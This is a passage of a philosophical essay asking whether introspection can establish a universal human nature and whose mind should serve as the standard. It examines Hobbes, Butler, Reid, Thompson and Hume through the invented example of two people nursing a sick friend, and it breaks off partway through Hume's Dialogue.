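# Can Introspection Reveal a Universal Human Nature, and Whose Mind Is the Standard?

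## The question and the argument from one's own mind

Introspection is observing or reporting one's own current or recent mental states and processes. Philosophers, preachers and psychologists have long described the motives and feelings they found in their own minds and offered the description as an account of human nature. Because people differ in temper, imagination and conscience, these accounts conflict. This raises the questions of whether introspection can discover anything about people in general and, when two honest observers disagree, whose mind should be the standard for everyone else's.

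Suppose that Martin and Ruth each spend a week nursing a sick friend and then try to work out why they did it. Martin finds that he wanted his friend to get well for the friend's own sake. Ruth finds that she wanted to avoid the guilt of staying away, keep a useful friendship and think well of herself. She finds some advantage to herself behind every kind impulse. Neither consults anyone else, but Martin sincerely concludes that human beings care about one another for each other's sake, while Ruth, just as sincerely, concludes that they care only about themselves.

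The example is based on a real dispute. In *Human Nature, and Other Sermons*, the eighteenth-century Anglican preacher Joseph Butler criticizes Thomas Hobbes by imagining a learned man who notices the good-will that people show each other, "retires within himself" to find its source, and announces that it is only the love of power. A generation later, David Hume discussed a broader version of the theory in *Of Self-love*, according to which even the most generous friendship is a modification of self-love.

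### Five steps from one mind to mankind

Martin and Ruth disagree about the result, but they reason in the same way. Call it the argument from one's own mind. With F standing for whatever feature the observer reports, it runs:

1. I seem to find F in myself.
2. My report is accurate.
3. Other people have F too.
4. F is therefore part of human nature.
5. F should therefore guide how people live, or how they judge one another.

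Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

Philosophers now use "introspection" rather narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to processes that concern one's own mind and what is going on in it now, or was a moment ago. Ruth can introspect a pang of guilt at the bedside. Her claim that her kindness always serves her own interest, however, describes a disposition, a settled tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Philosophers of mind generally doubt that anyone can introspect character traits directly, and Ruth has probably reached her conclusion by interpreting her past conduct through a theory. Hume noticed that a follower of Epicurus or Hobbes will readily admit that friendship exists, and will then resolve it into self-love by what he calls "philosophical chymistry". He also thought that several defenders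 of the selfish theory had been notably decent men. If Ruth is reasoning as they did, she may feel exactly what Martin feels and differ from him only in how she explains it. Her conclusion could still be true, of herself and of everyone, but she would have drawn it from the theory and not from introspection.

Martin's report of his own motives may be inaccurate. Hume grants that people often hide their main motive from themselves when it is mixed with others that vanity prefers. His example is a man who has lost a friend and patron and flatters himself that his grief is all generous. Martin may be making the same mistake if the friend he nursed is also his employer. But his mistake about himself would not show that nobody feels the concern he claimed, so the general conclusion could still be true. Hume also limits this kind of suspicion. He says that motives are hidden by being mixed with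 others, never by being too intricate to notice. A man who grieves for a friend who depended on *him* has lost no patron, so he does not have that selfish motive to hide.

If both reports are accurate, Martin is a warm man and Ruth a cold woman, and the two findings do not conflict. They contradict each other only when each person adds "and so is everyone else". Butler warned against treating one's own temper as the standard for the species. Hume thought he saw this error in cynics who observe many false pretences, feel "no very strong restraint in their own disposition", and conclude that all men are equally corrupt. Psychologists use the term *projection* for estimating other people's responses from one's own.

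Projection can also make an observer too sure of a feature that is strong in his own mind. George Combe's *Elements of Phrenology* gives an example. Phrenology was the nineteenth-century doctrine that the shape of the head shows the strength of a person's faculties, the basic powers of the mind, such as memory, compassion or conscience, which people may have in different degrees. Combe and his older colleague Johann Spurzheim disagreed about one supposed faculty, "concentrativeness". Combe wrote that everyone best understands the faculties that are largest in himself, that this one was larger in him than in Spurzheim, and that Spurzheim seemed to him never to have grasped what it did. Combe treated his own mind as the better instrument and his colleague's failure to find the feature as a deficiency. Someone could reason the same way without accepting phrenology's false claims about skulls.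 Spurzheim might have replied that Combe was generalising from a quirk. Neither man's introspection could settle who was right, though Combe did at least leave the point open to other inquirers.

Martin's and Ruth's generalisations also differ in what would prove or refute them. Ruth's allows no exceptions, so one act of real concern by anybody refutes it. Butler insists that such an affection proves his point however brief, weak or narrowly confined it is. Martin needs only one good case if he means that disinterested concern exists among human beings. If he means that everyone has it, Ruth is a counterexample, provided her report is accurate.

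Even a feature that everyone shares may not belong to human nature. Suppose every society brings up its children to feel uneasy when they neglect a sick friend. Martin and Ruth both find this unease in themselves and report it correctly, and everyone else has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces one traditional meaning of "nature" to Plato and Aristotle. In this sense, nature is only what remains after one subtracts the results of deliberate human action. Those results include the effects of upbringing, so the unease is not natural in this sense, though it may still be an excellent guide to conduct.

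Lastly, F may be real, common and natural, and still be a bad guide. Butler's example is anger, which in one ordinary sense of "natural" is as natural as a parent's affection. The two can pull the same person in opposite directions at once, so a person advised to follow whatever is natural in that sense would not know which to follow.

### Universal, typical and functional

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the phrase "human nature", which can mean what all human beings have (the universal sense), what most have (the typical sense), or what a sound human being should have (the functional sense).

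Colour vision shows how these senses differ. Most people can tell the full range of colours apart, but some cannot, for instance because they confuse red with green. Full colour vision is therefore not part of human nature in the universal sense, which allows no exceptions. It is part of human nature in the typical sense because most people have it. It is also part of human nature in the functional sense because telling colours apart is part of what human eyes are for, which is why doctors call its absence a defect. If an illness made most of the world colour-blind, full colour vision would stop being typical, but people would presumably still call colour blindness a defect.

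The typical sense depends on counting people, so anyone who uses it has to say which people count. Most psychologists study people alive today, and what is common among them may not have been common through most of the roughly 150,000 years since the species branched off. The functional sense is older. Aristotle reasoned that if the function of an eye is to enable its owner to see, a good eye is one that does this well. The contemporary philosopher Michael Thompson makes a related point about sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs". A three-legged cat does not refute them, and he thinks such sentences can be true even of features that are statistically rare. Many biologists and philosophers of biology reply that, in evolutionary theory, no form is privileged among the members of a species, and some of them deny that a species has a nature at all.

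Compassion is a harder case than colour vision. Butler concedes that some people are in great measure without natural affection for others, but answers that human nature must be judged "by what appears in the common world, in the bulk of mankind". He thus gives up the universal sense of human nature and keeps the typical one. The comparison with colour vision starts to fail when we ask whether compassion belongs to human nature in the functional sense. Opticians have agreed tests for colour vision, and nobody disputes what eyes do, but people don't agree on what compassion is for or how much of it a sound person has. Martin may say that Ruth lacks something, as a colour-blind person does, while Ruth may say that Martin suffers from a softness that clouds his judgement. Their introspective reports are consistent with either verdict, because neither contains any information about what a sound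 human being should feel.

The five steps look like a proof because "human nature" has two meanings. The move from "other people have F" to "F is part of human nature" is easy if the phrase means what is typical. The move from there to "F should guide us" is tempting if it means what a sound human being should have. An arguer who switches meanings partway gets from a fact about many people to a rule for all of them without defending the rule.

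### What is common, and whose mind has authority

"Standard" has a similar double use. A standard is the mind, or the feature of minds, by which people describe or judge others. It can be descriptive, meaning what is common, or normative, meaning what is authoritative. A normative standard can be rare, like the platinum bar that once defined the length of the metre, which ordinary rulers still had to match.

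Butler makes this distinction within a single mind, between power and authority. He takes conscience to be the faculty by which people approve or disapprove of their own motives and actions. A stronger passion often overrides conscience, but conscience keeps its right to govern, as a lawful ruler does when a usurper holds the throne. Someone who observed only which motive won would therefore learn nothing about which had authority.

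Likewise, knowing what most people are like does not settle whose judgement is right. If a perfect census of motives found that 95 people in every 100 are like Martin, Ruth's theory of mankind would be false, and she would know that she is unusual. But the census would not show that she should trust Martin's judgement over her own about what she owes a sick friend. If only 5 in 100 were like Martin, that would not make him wrong to care. Similarly, most people misjudge long odds, and nobody infers that the majority's guess is the true probability.

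One could still argue that what is common to people has authority over them, but that argument has to be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* makes a similar point about the capacities that shape human life, such as reason and language. Even if they help explain how people live, it takes a further argument to show that they set norms. Aristotle's attempt is the best known. He argues that a good thing of any kind does well whatever that kind characteristically does, and that human beings characteristically exercise reason, so a good human being lives a life in which reason plays a central part. Philippa Foot and other recent followers of Aristotle compare moral judgement with the judgement that a plant or an animal is a healthy specimen of its species. Critics answer that judgements of this second kind lack the authority that moral demands are supposed to have. An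 oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, but it has not failed in a duty. Martha Nussbaum, who also works in Aristotle's tradition, says that people must use their own ethical judgement to decide which lives count as fully human. This avoids the gap between human nature and norms, but human nature so understood already contains the moral judgement and cannot be independent evidence for it.

Descriptive findings still bear on the normative question. A morality that demanded feelings no human being could have would be useless as a guide, and anyone who chooses a judge of conduct needs to know whether that judge cannot feel something that most people can. But the findings alone are not enough to determine who the judge should be.

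People have responded to the argument from one's own mind in four ways. Those who would look within with care hold that a person who guards against his own peculiarities can find in himself the principles that others share, including a conscience with authority over the rest. Those who would compare many people rely on observation instead of inferring from themselves to others. The Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall did this when, on Combe's account, he noticed that brothers, sisters and schoolfellows with nearly the same education had quite different talents and dispositions. Those who defer to qualified judges give special weight to verdicts that rest on experience, impartiality, knowledge or sensitivity. The judges they propose range roughly from the ordinary reasonable person to a fully informed, ideal reasoner. The word "conscience" had much the same range among the lawyers who heard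 Butler preach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*. Those who deny that there is one standard hold that Martin and Ruth may each have described a human way of being, and that no further fact makes either of them the model for the other.

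## Looking within: Hobbes, Butler and Reid

The best reason to begin with one's own mind is that nobody can look into anyone else's. Ruth can watch Martin carry soup to a sick friend for a week, but she can't see whether he is kind, bored or hoping for an inheritance. To understand his conduct, she has to draw on what it would mean if she did the same. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based a method on this point in the Introduction to *Leviathan* (1651).

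### Hobbes and the reader's agreement

Hobbes starts with a saying fashionable in his day, that people gain wisdom by reading men, not books. He complains that those who repeated it mostly used it as an excuse to disparage one another in private. He prefers an older saying, which he translates as "read thyself". He argues that anyone who looks into himself and considers what he does when he thinks, hopes or fears, and on what grounds, will learn what other people think and feel on similar occasions.

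Hobbes restricts the method to the passions themselves. He says that desire, fear and hope are the same in everyone, but that the things people desire, fear and hope for vary with their constitution and education, and that people hide them well. A man who dreads dogs can learn from his own case what dread is and how it makes a person behave, but not that his neighbour dreads poverty. So Hobbes's inference from himself to other people is fairly safe only for kinds of passion.

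He also explains why watching other people is not enough. Their actions sometimes reveal their intentions, but interpreting those actions without comparing them with our own is like deciphering without a key. The interpreter will trust too much or too little, depending on whether he is a good or bad man. Hobbes aims this warning at people who judge others by their actions, but it seems to apply equally to a bad man who looks into himself and concludes that mankind is bad.

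Hobbes's restriction to passions creates a problem for him on the question that divides Martin and Ruth. Both wanted something when they nursed their friend, but they disagree about whether people in such cases want the friend's recovery or their own peace of mind. They disagree about the object of a passion, so by Hobbes's own rule neither can settle the question for mankind by looking within. Yet Hobbes took a side when he defined pity as imagining a future calamity to oneself, prompted by the sight of someone else's. He could reply that pity is a kind of passion with its object built in, but then the line between passions and objects is no longer firm enough to protect his inference to other people. His politics has the same problem, because it needs people to share a fear of violent death, which is a fear with a particular object.

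Hobbes thinks that someone who governs a nation must find mankind in himself, rather than this or that man, and that this is harder than learning a language or a science. Once Hobbes has set down his own findings in order, the reader has only to consider "if he also find not the same in himself". He says this kind of doctrine allows no other demonstration.

The test has merit because each reader examines a mind that Hobbes could not. If thousands of readers in different countries and centuries find what he found, the evidence no longer comes from one man. But someone who has just read that pity is fear for oneself will look for fear, and may well find some, since seeing someone ill often makes people think of their own health. His agreement would be stronger evidence if he had described his feelings before he read the theory.

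Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose that Martin reads Hobbes on pity, looks into himself and finds nothing of the kind. Martin may have looked carelessly or flattered himself, he may be unusual, or Hobbes may have described only himself. The test can't show which explanation is right. If Hobbes dismisses every dissenting reader as careless, then other readers' agreement is no evidence for his account, because no reader's report could have counted against it. If he accepts Martin's report, his account is not true of everyone. He could still say that it is true of most people, but he would then need to know how many readers are like Martin, and he can't learn that by looking within.

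Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a reader who doubts that people are naturally inclined to distrust and attack each other. He points to the reader's own habits instead of telling him to look harder. The reader arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests even inside his own house, although there are laws and officers to protect him. Hobbes asks what the reader must think of his neighbours, servants and children if he does this. This is a better test, because the reader cannot easily deny what he does. But it supports less than Hobbes wanted, because a man will lock his door even if he thinks only one passer-by in a thousand is a thief.

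### Butler's checks and cautions

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), Butler treats whether people ever feel good-will towards each other as a question of fact that reasoning alone cannot answer. He names three kinds of evidence: inward perception, people's actions in a variety of circumstances, and the testimony of mankind. He uses the last two to correct the first.

Butler rejects Hobbes's theory that good-will is only the love of power. He points out that a person often wishes a friend some good that he cannot provide himself, and is glad when somebody else provides it, though love of power gives him no reason to be. A person may also prefer to help one person rather than another when helping either would exercise his power equally. And if good-will were only delight in using power, it would be the same motive as cruelty, since hurting people exercises power just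 as well.

Suppose, similarly, that Ruth moves abroad, where nobody can blame her for her absence, and hears that her friend has recovered in a stranger's care. If she is glad, her wish to avoid guilt and keep a useful friendship explains little of her gladness. If she answers that the news merely relieved her of a worry, she can ask herself whether she would have been just as content to forget she ever had the friend. Questions like these are more useful than "Why did I do it?" because the rival theories predict different answers to them. They give self-examination its best chance, provided people can report such feelings accurately, which experiments would have to test.

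Butler also separates feelings that usually come together. The sight of someone in distress may produce sorrow for that person, some satisfaction at being free of the trouble, and the thought that it could happen to oneself. Only the sorrow is compassion. Any of the three can be the strongest, and he supposes that people sometimes feel one or both of the others without the sorrow. If so, Hobbes noticed a real feeling and mistook it for the whole of pity, and Ruth may be reporting her own case correctly.

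Butler also warns against mistaking the effects of particular customs, "though observable in several", for human nature, and against leaving out the highest principle in the mind. The warning about custom is harder to follow than the one about one's own temper. Martin discovers that he is unusually warm when he meets Ruth, but everyone he has met may share his customs. Butler may have mistaken custom for nature himself. His list of things that people condemn regardless of their consequences includes treachery, meanness and certain "indecencies", which he calls shocking to human nature. But ideas of decency differ a good deal between societies. A preacher in eighteenth-century England could feel the shock without being able to tell from the feeling whether it came from nature or his upbringing.

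He admits that people agree less about the standard for the mind than about the standard for the body, but answers that the shape of the human body is not exactly settled either, "yet we understand one another" when we speak of it. This is a good reply to anyone who demands precision. Nobody can say exactly how long a normal human arm can be, but any child can draw a person. The comparison helps less in explaining how we come to know the standard. Children learn the shape of the body by seeing hundreds of bodies, and people who disagree about it can look at more.

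Butler admits that some people lack natural affection for others, but he appeals to "the bulk of mankind" and offers an argument from parity. Some people also lack the ordinary affection for themselves. If heartless people showed that benevolence is no part of human nature, self-destructive people would show the same of self-love. Hobbes's followers cannot accept that, so they have to let Butler treat the heartless as exceptions. The argument works well against them, but it does not establish how many people are heartless, and Butler did no counting. When he describes the bulk of mankind, he relies on what he has seen of the world rather than on introspection.

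### Strength and authority

Butler imagines an objector who accepts his account of what people are like but asks what it has to do with virtue. The objector agrees that people feel compassion and have a conscience, and that, as far as anyone can tell, everybody would approve of humanity rather than cruelty if interest and passion didn't interfere. But he says that interest and passion are often too strong for conscience. He argues that an animal acts according to its nature when it follows whichever instinct is strongest at the moment, and that the same is true of humans, for whom reflection is one more instinct. On this view, the ambitious man, the miser and the kind man all follow their natures, and the virtuous man has no right to blame the others.

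This seriously challenges anyone who hopes to find a standard by looking within, because it makes each person's temper their own standard. Butler replies in four steps.

Butler begins with the phrase "following nature". If it meant acting on one's strongest motive, nobody could fail to follow nature, since everybody always does what he pleases. The ancient moralists used the phrase to distinguish virtue from vice, so they must have meant something else. The objector could still say that the ancients were confused.

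Butler next compares an animal with a man. The animal takes a bait and dies in a trap, and its behaviour fits its nature. The man foresees the same ruin and rushes into it for a moment's pleasure. He too follows his strongest desire, but his action is out of proportion to the kind of creature he is, and Butler calls it unnatural. It cannot be unnatural merely because he went against one part of his nature, reasonable self-love. Holding back would have gone against another part, his appetite, and nobody thinks that unnatural. Nor did he go against his strongest motive, because he obeyed it. Butler concludes that self-love differs in kind from appetite and ranks above it, whichever is stronger.

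Butler has now found one principle that outranks another without overpowering it, and he makes the same claim for conscience. An appetite aims at its object even when getting it requires injuring someone, whereas conscience judges whether to pursue the object. Nobody can explain conscience without mentioning judgement and direction, so Butler thinks the right to govern is part of the idea of conscience.

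The argument ends with a reduction to absurdity. If motives differed only in strength, a man who murdered his father from an overpowering motive would be acting in keeping with his nature just as much as a man who cared for his father. We would then have to approve of both actions equally, even on calm reflection, which nobody can do.

If Butler's argument succeeds, it replaces the question of whose mind is the standard with the question of which part of the mind should rule. Compassion moves Martin more strongly than Ruth, but both can have the same inner constitution, with conscience at its head, and what each owes a sick friend need not depend on how warmly they feel. Butler compares the mind to a tree or a machine, which one cannot understand from a list of its parts without knowing how they are related. He adds that nobody has ever had a perfectly ordered mind, so he needs to find the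 ruling principle inside each person rather than a model person.

The example of the trap is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that it is senseless to ruin oneself for a trifle. It shows that people distinguish their strongest motive from the one they have most reason to follow. The step from self-love to conscience is weaker. It is easy to see why self-love should overrule an appetite, since it takes account of much more of the person's good. Butler gives no comparable reason for letting conscience overrule everything else. He says that judging and directing belong to the idea of conscience, but this shows only that conscience claims authority, not that it has it.

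The objector can also escape the reduction to absurdity by saying that the murder did suit the murderer's nature, and that we condemn it because of what it did to his father. The absurdity follows only if the sole reason to approve of an action is that it suits the person who does it.

Butler also relied on a belief that many of his modern readers don't share, that God put conscience in the mind to govern it, just as He made eyes for seeing. Without a designer, we need another account of what conscience is for. Evolutionary theory may give reasons to expect minds to be alike, but showing that one part of the mind has the right to rule the rest would take a further argument.

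### When conscience is silent or cruel

A foreman might beat a slow apprentice and, once calm, feel no disapproval of what he did. Butler holds that every man has a conscience and that it passes judgement whether or not he consults it. He would probably say that the foreman has stifled his. If so, Butler's account still holds, because the foreman has the rule of right within him and refuses to attend to it.

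But perhaps the foreman never had a conscience. Butler bases the obligation to follow conscience on its being the law of one's *own* nature, and in this case it is the law only of other people's natures. They could call the foreman defective, as one calls a blind eye defective, and point out that most people are not like him. They may also have excellent reasons to stop him, but they cannot tell him that he is disobeying himself. He cannot find out by introspection whether he has completely silenced his conscience or never had one, because the two would seem the same to him.

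A person whose conscience approves of cruelty is a worse problem, because Butler's argument gives him a reason to carry on. A judge who sends heretics to the stake, for example, may sincerely believe that he is doing right. Butler thinks that a plain, honest man who asks himself before acting whether the act is right will nearly always answer correctly. He mentions two apparent exceptions, partiality to oneself and superstition.

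He does not accept partiality as a real exception. A man who thinks it fair to do what he would call oppressive in somebody else is being dishonest, and he can discover this by imagining somebody else doing it. The foreman feels nothing about beating the apprentice, but he might be indignant if his own son were beaten by another foreman for the same fault. This is a valuable check that anyone can make within his own mind, but it will not catch a man who is consistently harsh and thinks his own son should be beaten too.

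Butler concedes that superstition "may perhaps be somewhat of an exception", but he says no more about it there. The judge can pass the test that exposes partiality, because he may sincerely hold that he should burn too if he became a heretic. The most promising defence of Butler is that the judge is wrong about the facts. His conscience approves of saving souls, he believes that the fire will save them, and he would condemn it if he knew that it saved nobody. That may be true of some persecutors, but it means that conscience has authority only in people who are properly informed, and someone has to decide who they are.

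The defence does not work at all for a man who makes no mistake about the facts. In a society that practises blood feuds, he may believe that he owes it to his dead brother to kill the murderer's cousin. Butler would say that custom has corrupted this man's conscience, but the man could reply that custom has made Butler soft. Each has looked within and found a verdict that seems to him authoritative, so we still have to ask whose conscience is the standard. Butler's argument plausibly explains how a person with a decent conscience should treat his other motives, but it gives no way to tell which consciences are decent.

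### Reid's single specimen

Butler compared the standard of the mind to the shape of the body. A generation later the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), used a similar comparison to show how little one observer has to go on. An anatomist of the body can examine people of every age, sex and condition, and can see clearly in one specimen what is obscure or abnormal in another, but an anatomist of the mind can examine only his own with any accuracy. He can observe what other people do and say, but these signs are mostly ambiguous, and he has to interpret them by what he finds in himself.

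Hobbes had also said that we need a key to interpret other people, and had taken this as a reason to begin with oneself. Reid saw it as a weakness in the evidence. A man who misunderstands himself will misunderstand others in the same way, so his observations of them will seem to confirm his mistake. Reid thought nobody had ever produced a complete and accurate account of even one person's mind. Such an account would still be "the anatomy of one particular subject", and it would be wrong if applied to mankind because, he believed, human minds differ from each other more than the members of any other species do.

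Reid explains this diversity by upbringing. He thinks nature fully develops the powers that people share with animals and need to survive, but plants only the seeds of the others, including reasoning, taste and morals. A savage who lives on wild fruit and spring water has in him the seeds of a logician, an orator and a saint, but neither he nor anyone else can easily perceive them. Life in society perfects some of these powers, distorts others and perhaps destroys a few.

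If Reid is right, Ruth learns less than she thinks when she looks for concern for others and fails to find it, because the seed of it may be there, undeveloped. Martin's introspection is no more reliable, since what he finds may be the product of an unusual upbringing. The idea of hidden seeds is also easy to abuse, because a philosopher can claim that any virtue he likes is present in people who show no sign of it. To support the claim, he would have to show that the virtue appears in people brought up in a wide range of ways.

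Reid saw a further difficulty, which is that habit and association have already mixed and altered children's original perceptions before they are able to reflect. He compares the mind to a chemist who has compounded and distilled his materials until nobody can tell what they were at first. Adults cannot remember how these changes happened because they did not make them deliberately. Reid thought a full history of one child's mind, from its first sensations to the use of reason, would teach more about the human faculties than every philosophical system put together, but reflection "comes too late" to observe it. Hume objected to experiments on oneself because he thought they disturb the thing being observed.

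Reid did not give up the inquiry. He advised the philosopher to be humble, follow the thread as far as he could, and then stop, so that someone with sharper eyes might take it further. He feared brilliant investigators more than stupid ones, because the brilliant ones use imagination to fill in what they failed to observe.

Reid's *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) appeals to other minds as well as one's own. Everyone, he says, is conscious of a mind in himself and has good enough evidence of something similar in other people. In the sixth essay he asks how to recognise first principles, which are beliefs that people hold because of the way they are made and not because of an argument, such as the belief that the things one distinctly remembers really happened. He thinks that philosophers have no advantage over labourers on such matters, and that any sane person free from prejudice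 is competent to judge.

Reid offers several marks of a first principle. One is that people in different ages and nations, educated and uneducated, agree on it. He gives this agreement great weight unless somebody can point to an equally widespread prejudice that would explain it. Another mark is that the belief has left traces in the structure of languages. If all languages distinguish between acting and being acted on, or between a thing and its qualities, then the people who formed those languages presumably drew the same distinctions in their thinking. He adds that a first principle appears too early in life for teaching or reasoning to have produced it, that people cannot manage their lives without it, and that they find its denial ridiculous as well as false.

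Some of these marks answer difficulties that Reid had raised in the *Inquiry*. Adults cannot remember the beginnings of their own minds, but they can observe what children believe before anyone has taught them. Language is useful evidence because so many people shaped it, and hardly any of them were defending a theory. Butler had already used ordinary language against Hobbes in a small way. Hobbes asked why we pity our friends in distress more than we pity strangers. If pity is fear for oneself, the question becomes why we fear our friends more than strangers, which is plainly not what anyone was asking. So people do not mean fear for themselves when they talk about pity, whatever they feel when they see a friend in distress.

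Evidence from language is limited because it shows how people think, and a whole people can think wrongly, like those who first spoke of the sun going round the earth. A Scottish professor of the time also probably knew too few languages to support a claim about all of them. General agreement has a similar weakness, since nobody will point out a prejudice that everyone shares. The marks work best for beliefs such as trust in memory, which Martin and Ruth share and could not live without. They work less well for moral beliefs. Ruth has managed perfectly well while believing that all kindness is selfish, and many people find her view mistaken or unpleasant but not absurd.

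All these marks except the last two require the philosopher to find out about other people. This makes Reid's version of looking within much safer than Hobbes's, but also less purely introspective.

### Thompson on knowing the human form from inside

Reid thought that we learn what human beings are like by examining specimens, and that the philosopher unfortunately has only one. Michael Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, holds that some of this knowledge does not depend on examining specimens.

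He begins with a naturalist who discovers a new species, the "umbrella jelly", and writes in a monograph that its egg develops into a polyp and then into an adult. As with the four-legged cat, exceptions do not refute the description, though here they far outnumber the cases that fit it. If even a large share of the eggs survived, jellyfish would soon fill the sea. The naturalist can also use the monograph to judge that a particular jelly is defective, for instance because it lacks a tentacle.

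The naturalist learns all this by observation. Thompson argues that human beings can learn some things about their own form of life in another way. Put in the first person, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I know that I am in pain, or that I am thinking, without observing myself.
2. Pain and thought are not private peculiarities like a small scar on the forehead. An individual can have them only if its form of life includes the capacity for them.
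3. The human form of life therefore includes the capacity for pain and thought.
4. I can know this without having examined anyone else.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Thompson supports with a comparison. A person who has never learned any method of calculation cannot suddenly be doing long division, whatever marks he makes with his pencil. Similarly, he thinks, a single creature cannot be in pain if pain has no place in the life of its kind. A Martian would need to study human beings through a telescope to find out that they can think, but a human being can find it out by reflecting on what must be true if he is thinking now.

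Thompson then suggests that moral knowledge might be similar. A person who judges an action unjust might be expressing knowledge, had from the inside, of how human practical reason works when it works well. Thompson does not claim to have proved this. He wants to remove one objection to it, that an ethics based on human nature would turn morality into a branch of biology.

If the argument succeeds, Reid was too pessimistic, because a person with only one specimen can know something about the species, though not very much. Martin and Ruth can both work out that human beings feel pain, think and act on purpose, but they never disagreed about that. They disagree about whether a sound human being cares about a friend for the friend's own sake. The second step does not help them settle this, because Martin's warmth or Ruth's coldness might be a peculiarity like the scar. A person who sees colours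 when he hears music cannot conclude that human beings in general do. To use the argument, one must already know which of one's features belong to the human form, and it is hard to see how one could learn that from self-awareness alone.

Thompson's jellyfish illustrates the difficulty. The naturalist at first takes the strange animal for a deformed member of a familiar species. He changes his mind when he finds the reef full of others like it. From the first specimen alone, he could not have told a defective jellyfish of one species from a healthy one of another.

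Thompson concedes much of this. He says that we can judge which practical thoughts and kinds of upbringing are sound for human beings only by using our own basic practical judgements, which each of us must recognise as the result of his own upbringing and reflection. He also accepts that an immoralist could adopt his whole account of what moral judgements are about. His example is Callicles, the character in Plato who regards ordinary justice as a spell that society casts on the strong. Callicles could agree that moral judgements describe the sound human form but insist that Thompson has described it wrongly.

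The main objection is that even if some people know the human form from within, the theory does not help anyone find out who those people are. Thompson and Callicles would each claim to speak from a sound human understanding, and each would attribute the other's view to a bad upbringing. A defender can reply that every moral theory must rely on moral judgements at some point, and that counting people would not show which of the two is right. That seems correct, and it means that Thompson is no worse off than many of his rivals. But someone who wants to know whose judgement to trust still has no answer.

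History could not decide between them either. Thompson remarks that humanity's violent history does not refute the claim that justice belongs to human nature, any more than the loss of nearly all of a species' eggs refutes the monograph on that species. He is right about the logic, but by the same logic the record of human kindness does not refute Callicles. *Changing Our Nature* raises the further question of whether naturalists such as Foot and Thompson can avoid assuming that the ground of ethics never changes. If the human form changes over time, a person who reads it correctly in himself may still be wrong about his ancestors.

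Thompson says that if his moral understanding is sound, he does his daughter no harm by bringing her up to share it. Callicles could say the same about bringing up his own daughter to despise justice.

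## Comparing many people: Hume, the phrenologists and statistical psychology

Hume wanted to start with other people, whereas Hobbes, Butler and Reid began with their own minds and consulted others to check or extend what they found. In the Introduction to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume plans a "science of man". He thinks all the other sciences depend on it, because people have to use their own faculties to judge mathematics and physics as much as morals. He says that we know no more about the essence of the mind than about that of a stone, so we can learn about either only by seeing what it does in different circumstances. He counts Butler among the writers who had begun this work.

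### Hume's experiments

Hume argues that he cannot experiment on his own mind as a physicist experiments on bodies. A physicist can find out how one body affects another by putting them together and watching. If Hume put himself in a situation to find out how it would affect him, his "reflection and premeditation" would disturb the natural working of his mind.

Ruth might want to know, for instance, whether she would help her friend if nobody ever found out. She lets herself into her friend's empty flat, scrubs the kitchen, and watches herself for pleasure or resentment. Because she is testing her own character and has a theory to defend, she might feel something quite different from what she would have felt if she had just noticed the dirty dishes and washed them.

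Hume therefore takes his evidence from ordinary life, observing and comparing how people behave in company, in business and in their pleasures. His objection applies to experiments that people plan on themselves, and much less to feelings that take them by surprise. It mostly doesn't apply to a test like Butler's. If Ruth hears that a stranger has nursed her friend back to health, she only has to remember whether she was glad. The objection also doesn't rule out experiments on people who don't know what the experimenter is looking for. Psychologists now run such experiments routinely, which gives them some of the advantage that Hume thought physicists had over moral philosophers.

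Hobbes would reply that anyone who interprets other people without consulting himself is deciphering without a key. Hume, in the section *Of Liberty and Necessity* of his first *Enquiry* (1748), describes how an observer could make a key. The observer infers people's motives from their actions, expressions and gestures, then uses what he learns to interpret further actions. Codebreakers work on a long message in a similar way, giving up a guess about one word if it turns later sentences into nonsense. Someone who takes every kindness for a bribe will likewise keep being surprised by people who are kind with nothing to gain. The observer probably still gets his first guesses from his own feelings, since he would hardly know what to look for if he had never been jealous or afraid, but he can now learn from people's later actions that a guess was wrong.

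### History and travellers' tales

Nobody lives long enough to meet every kind of person, so Hume also uses history. He calls the records of wars, intrigues and revolutions "collections of experiments", from which a philosopher can learn the principles of human nature as a naturalist learns about plants and minerals. He thinks they show that the same motives have moved people since the beginning of the world: ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand the Greeks and Romans can study the French and English.

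He adds that these passions are mixed in various degrees, so his claim allows Martin to have more friendship in him and Ruth more self-love, as long as both have the same passions. Hume also accepts that people differ in character, prejudice and opinion, and he takes the differences in manners between countries as evidence of how strongly custom and education mould the mind.

Hume is so sure which motives all people share that he uses them to judge witnesses. If a traveller described a people with no avarice, ambition or revenge, who enjoyed nothing but friendship, generosity and public spirit, Hume says we should know him for a liar as certainly as if he had described centaurs. This is reasonable up to a point, since one traveller may easily lie and everyone has met many people who have these vices. But if readers reject every report that conflicts with the uniformity of human nature, the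 reports they keep will support it whatever people are like. The rule does little harm in Hume's example, where a whole nation has none of the ordinary vices. It would do more harm if applied to a report that some distant people rarely felt jealous, because experience of Europeans could not show how likely that was.

Hume similarly explains odd behaviour in everyday life by hidden causes. An obliging man gives a peevish answer because he has toothache or has not had his dinner. A peasant can say only that a clock does not usually go right, whereas a clockmaker knows that a grain of dust may have stopped it. But the clockmaker can open the clock and look for the dust. A philosopher who blames hidden causes for every exception also needs to find those causes, or his principle will fit any conduct. Hume admits that sometimes nobody, not even the person who acted, can find the cause, and says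 that human characters are to some extent inconstant.

### Athens and France

Hume, in *A Dialogue*, tries his method on a difficult case. A traveller called Palamedes tells the narrator about Fourli, a civilised and intelligent nation where everyone admires a man named Alcheic. Alcheic married his sister and killed his own child. He joined twenty or thirty others in stabbing Usbek, a friend who had once saved his life, and the public thinks this his noblest act. When a colleague beat him, he took it patiently because he needed the man's help. He finally hanged himself, and people widely applauded him for it.

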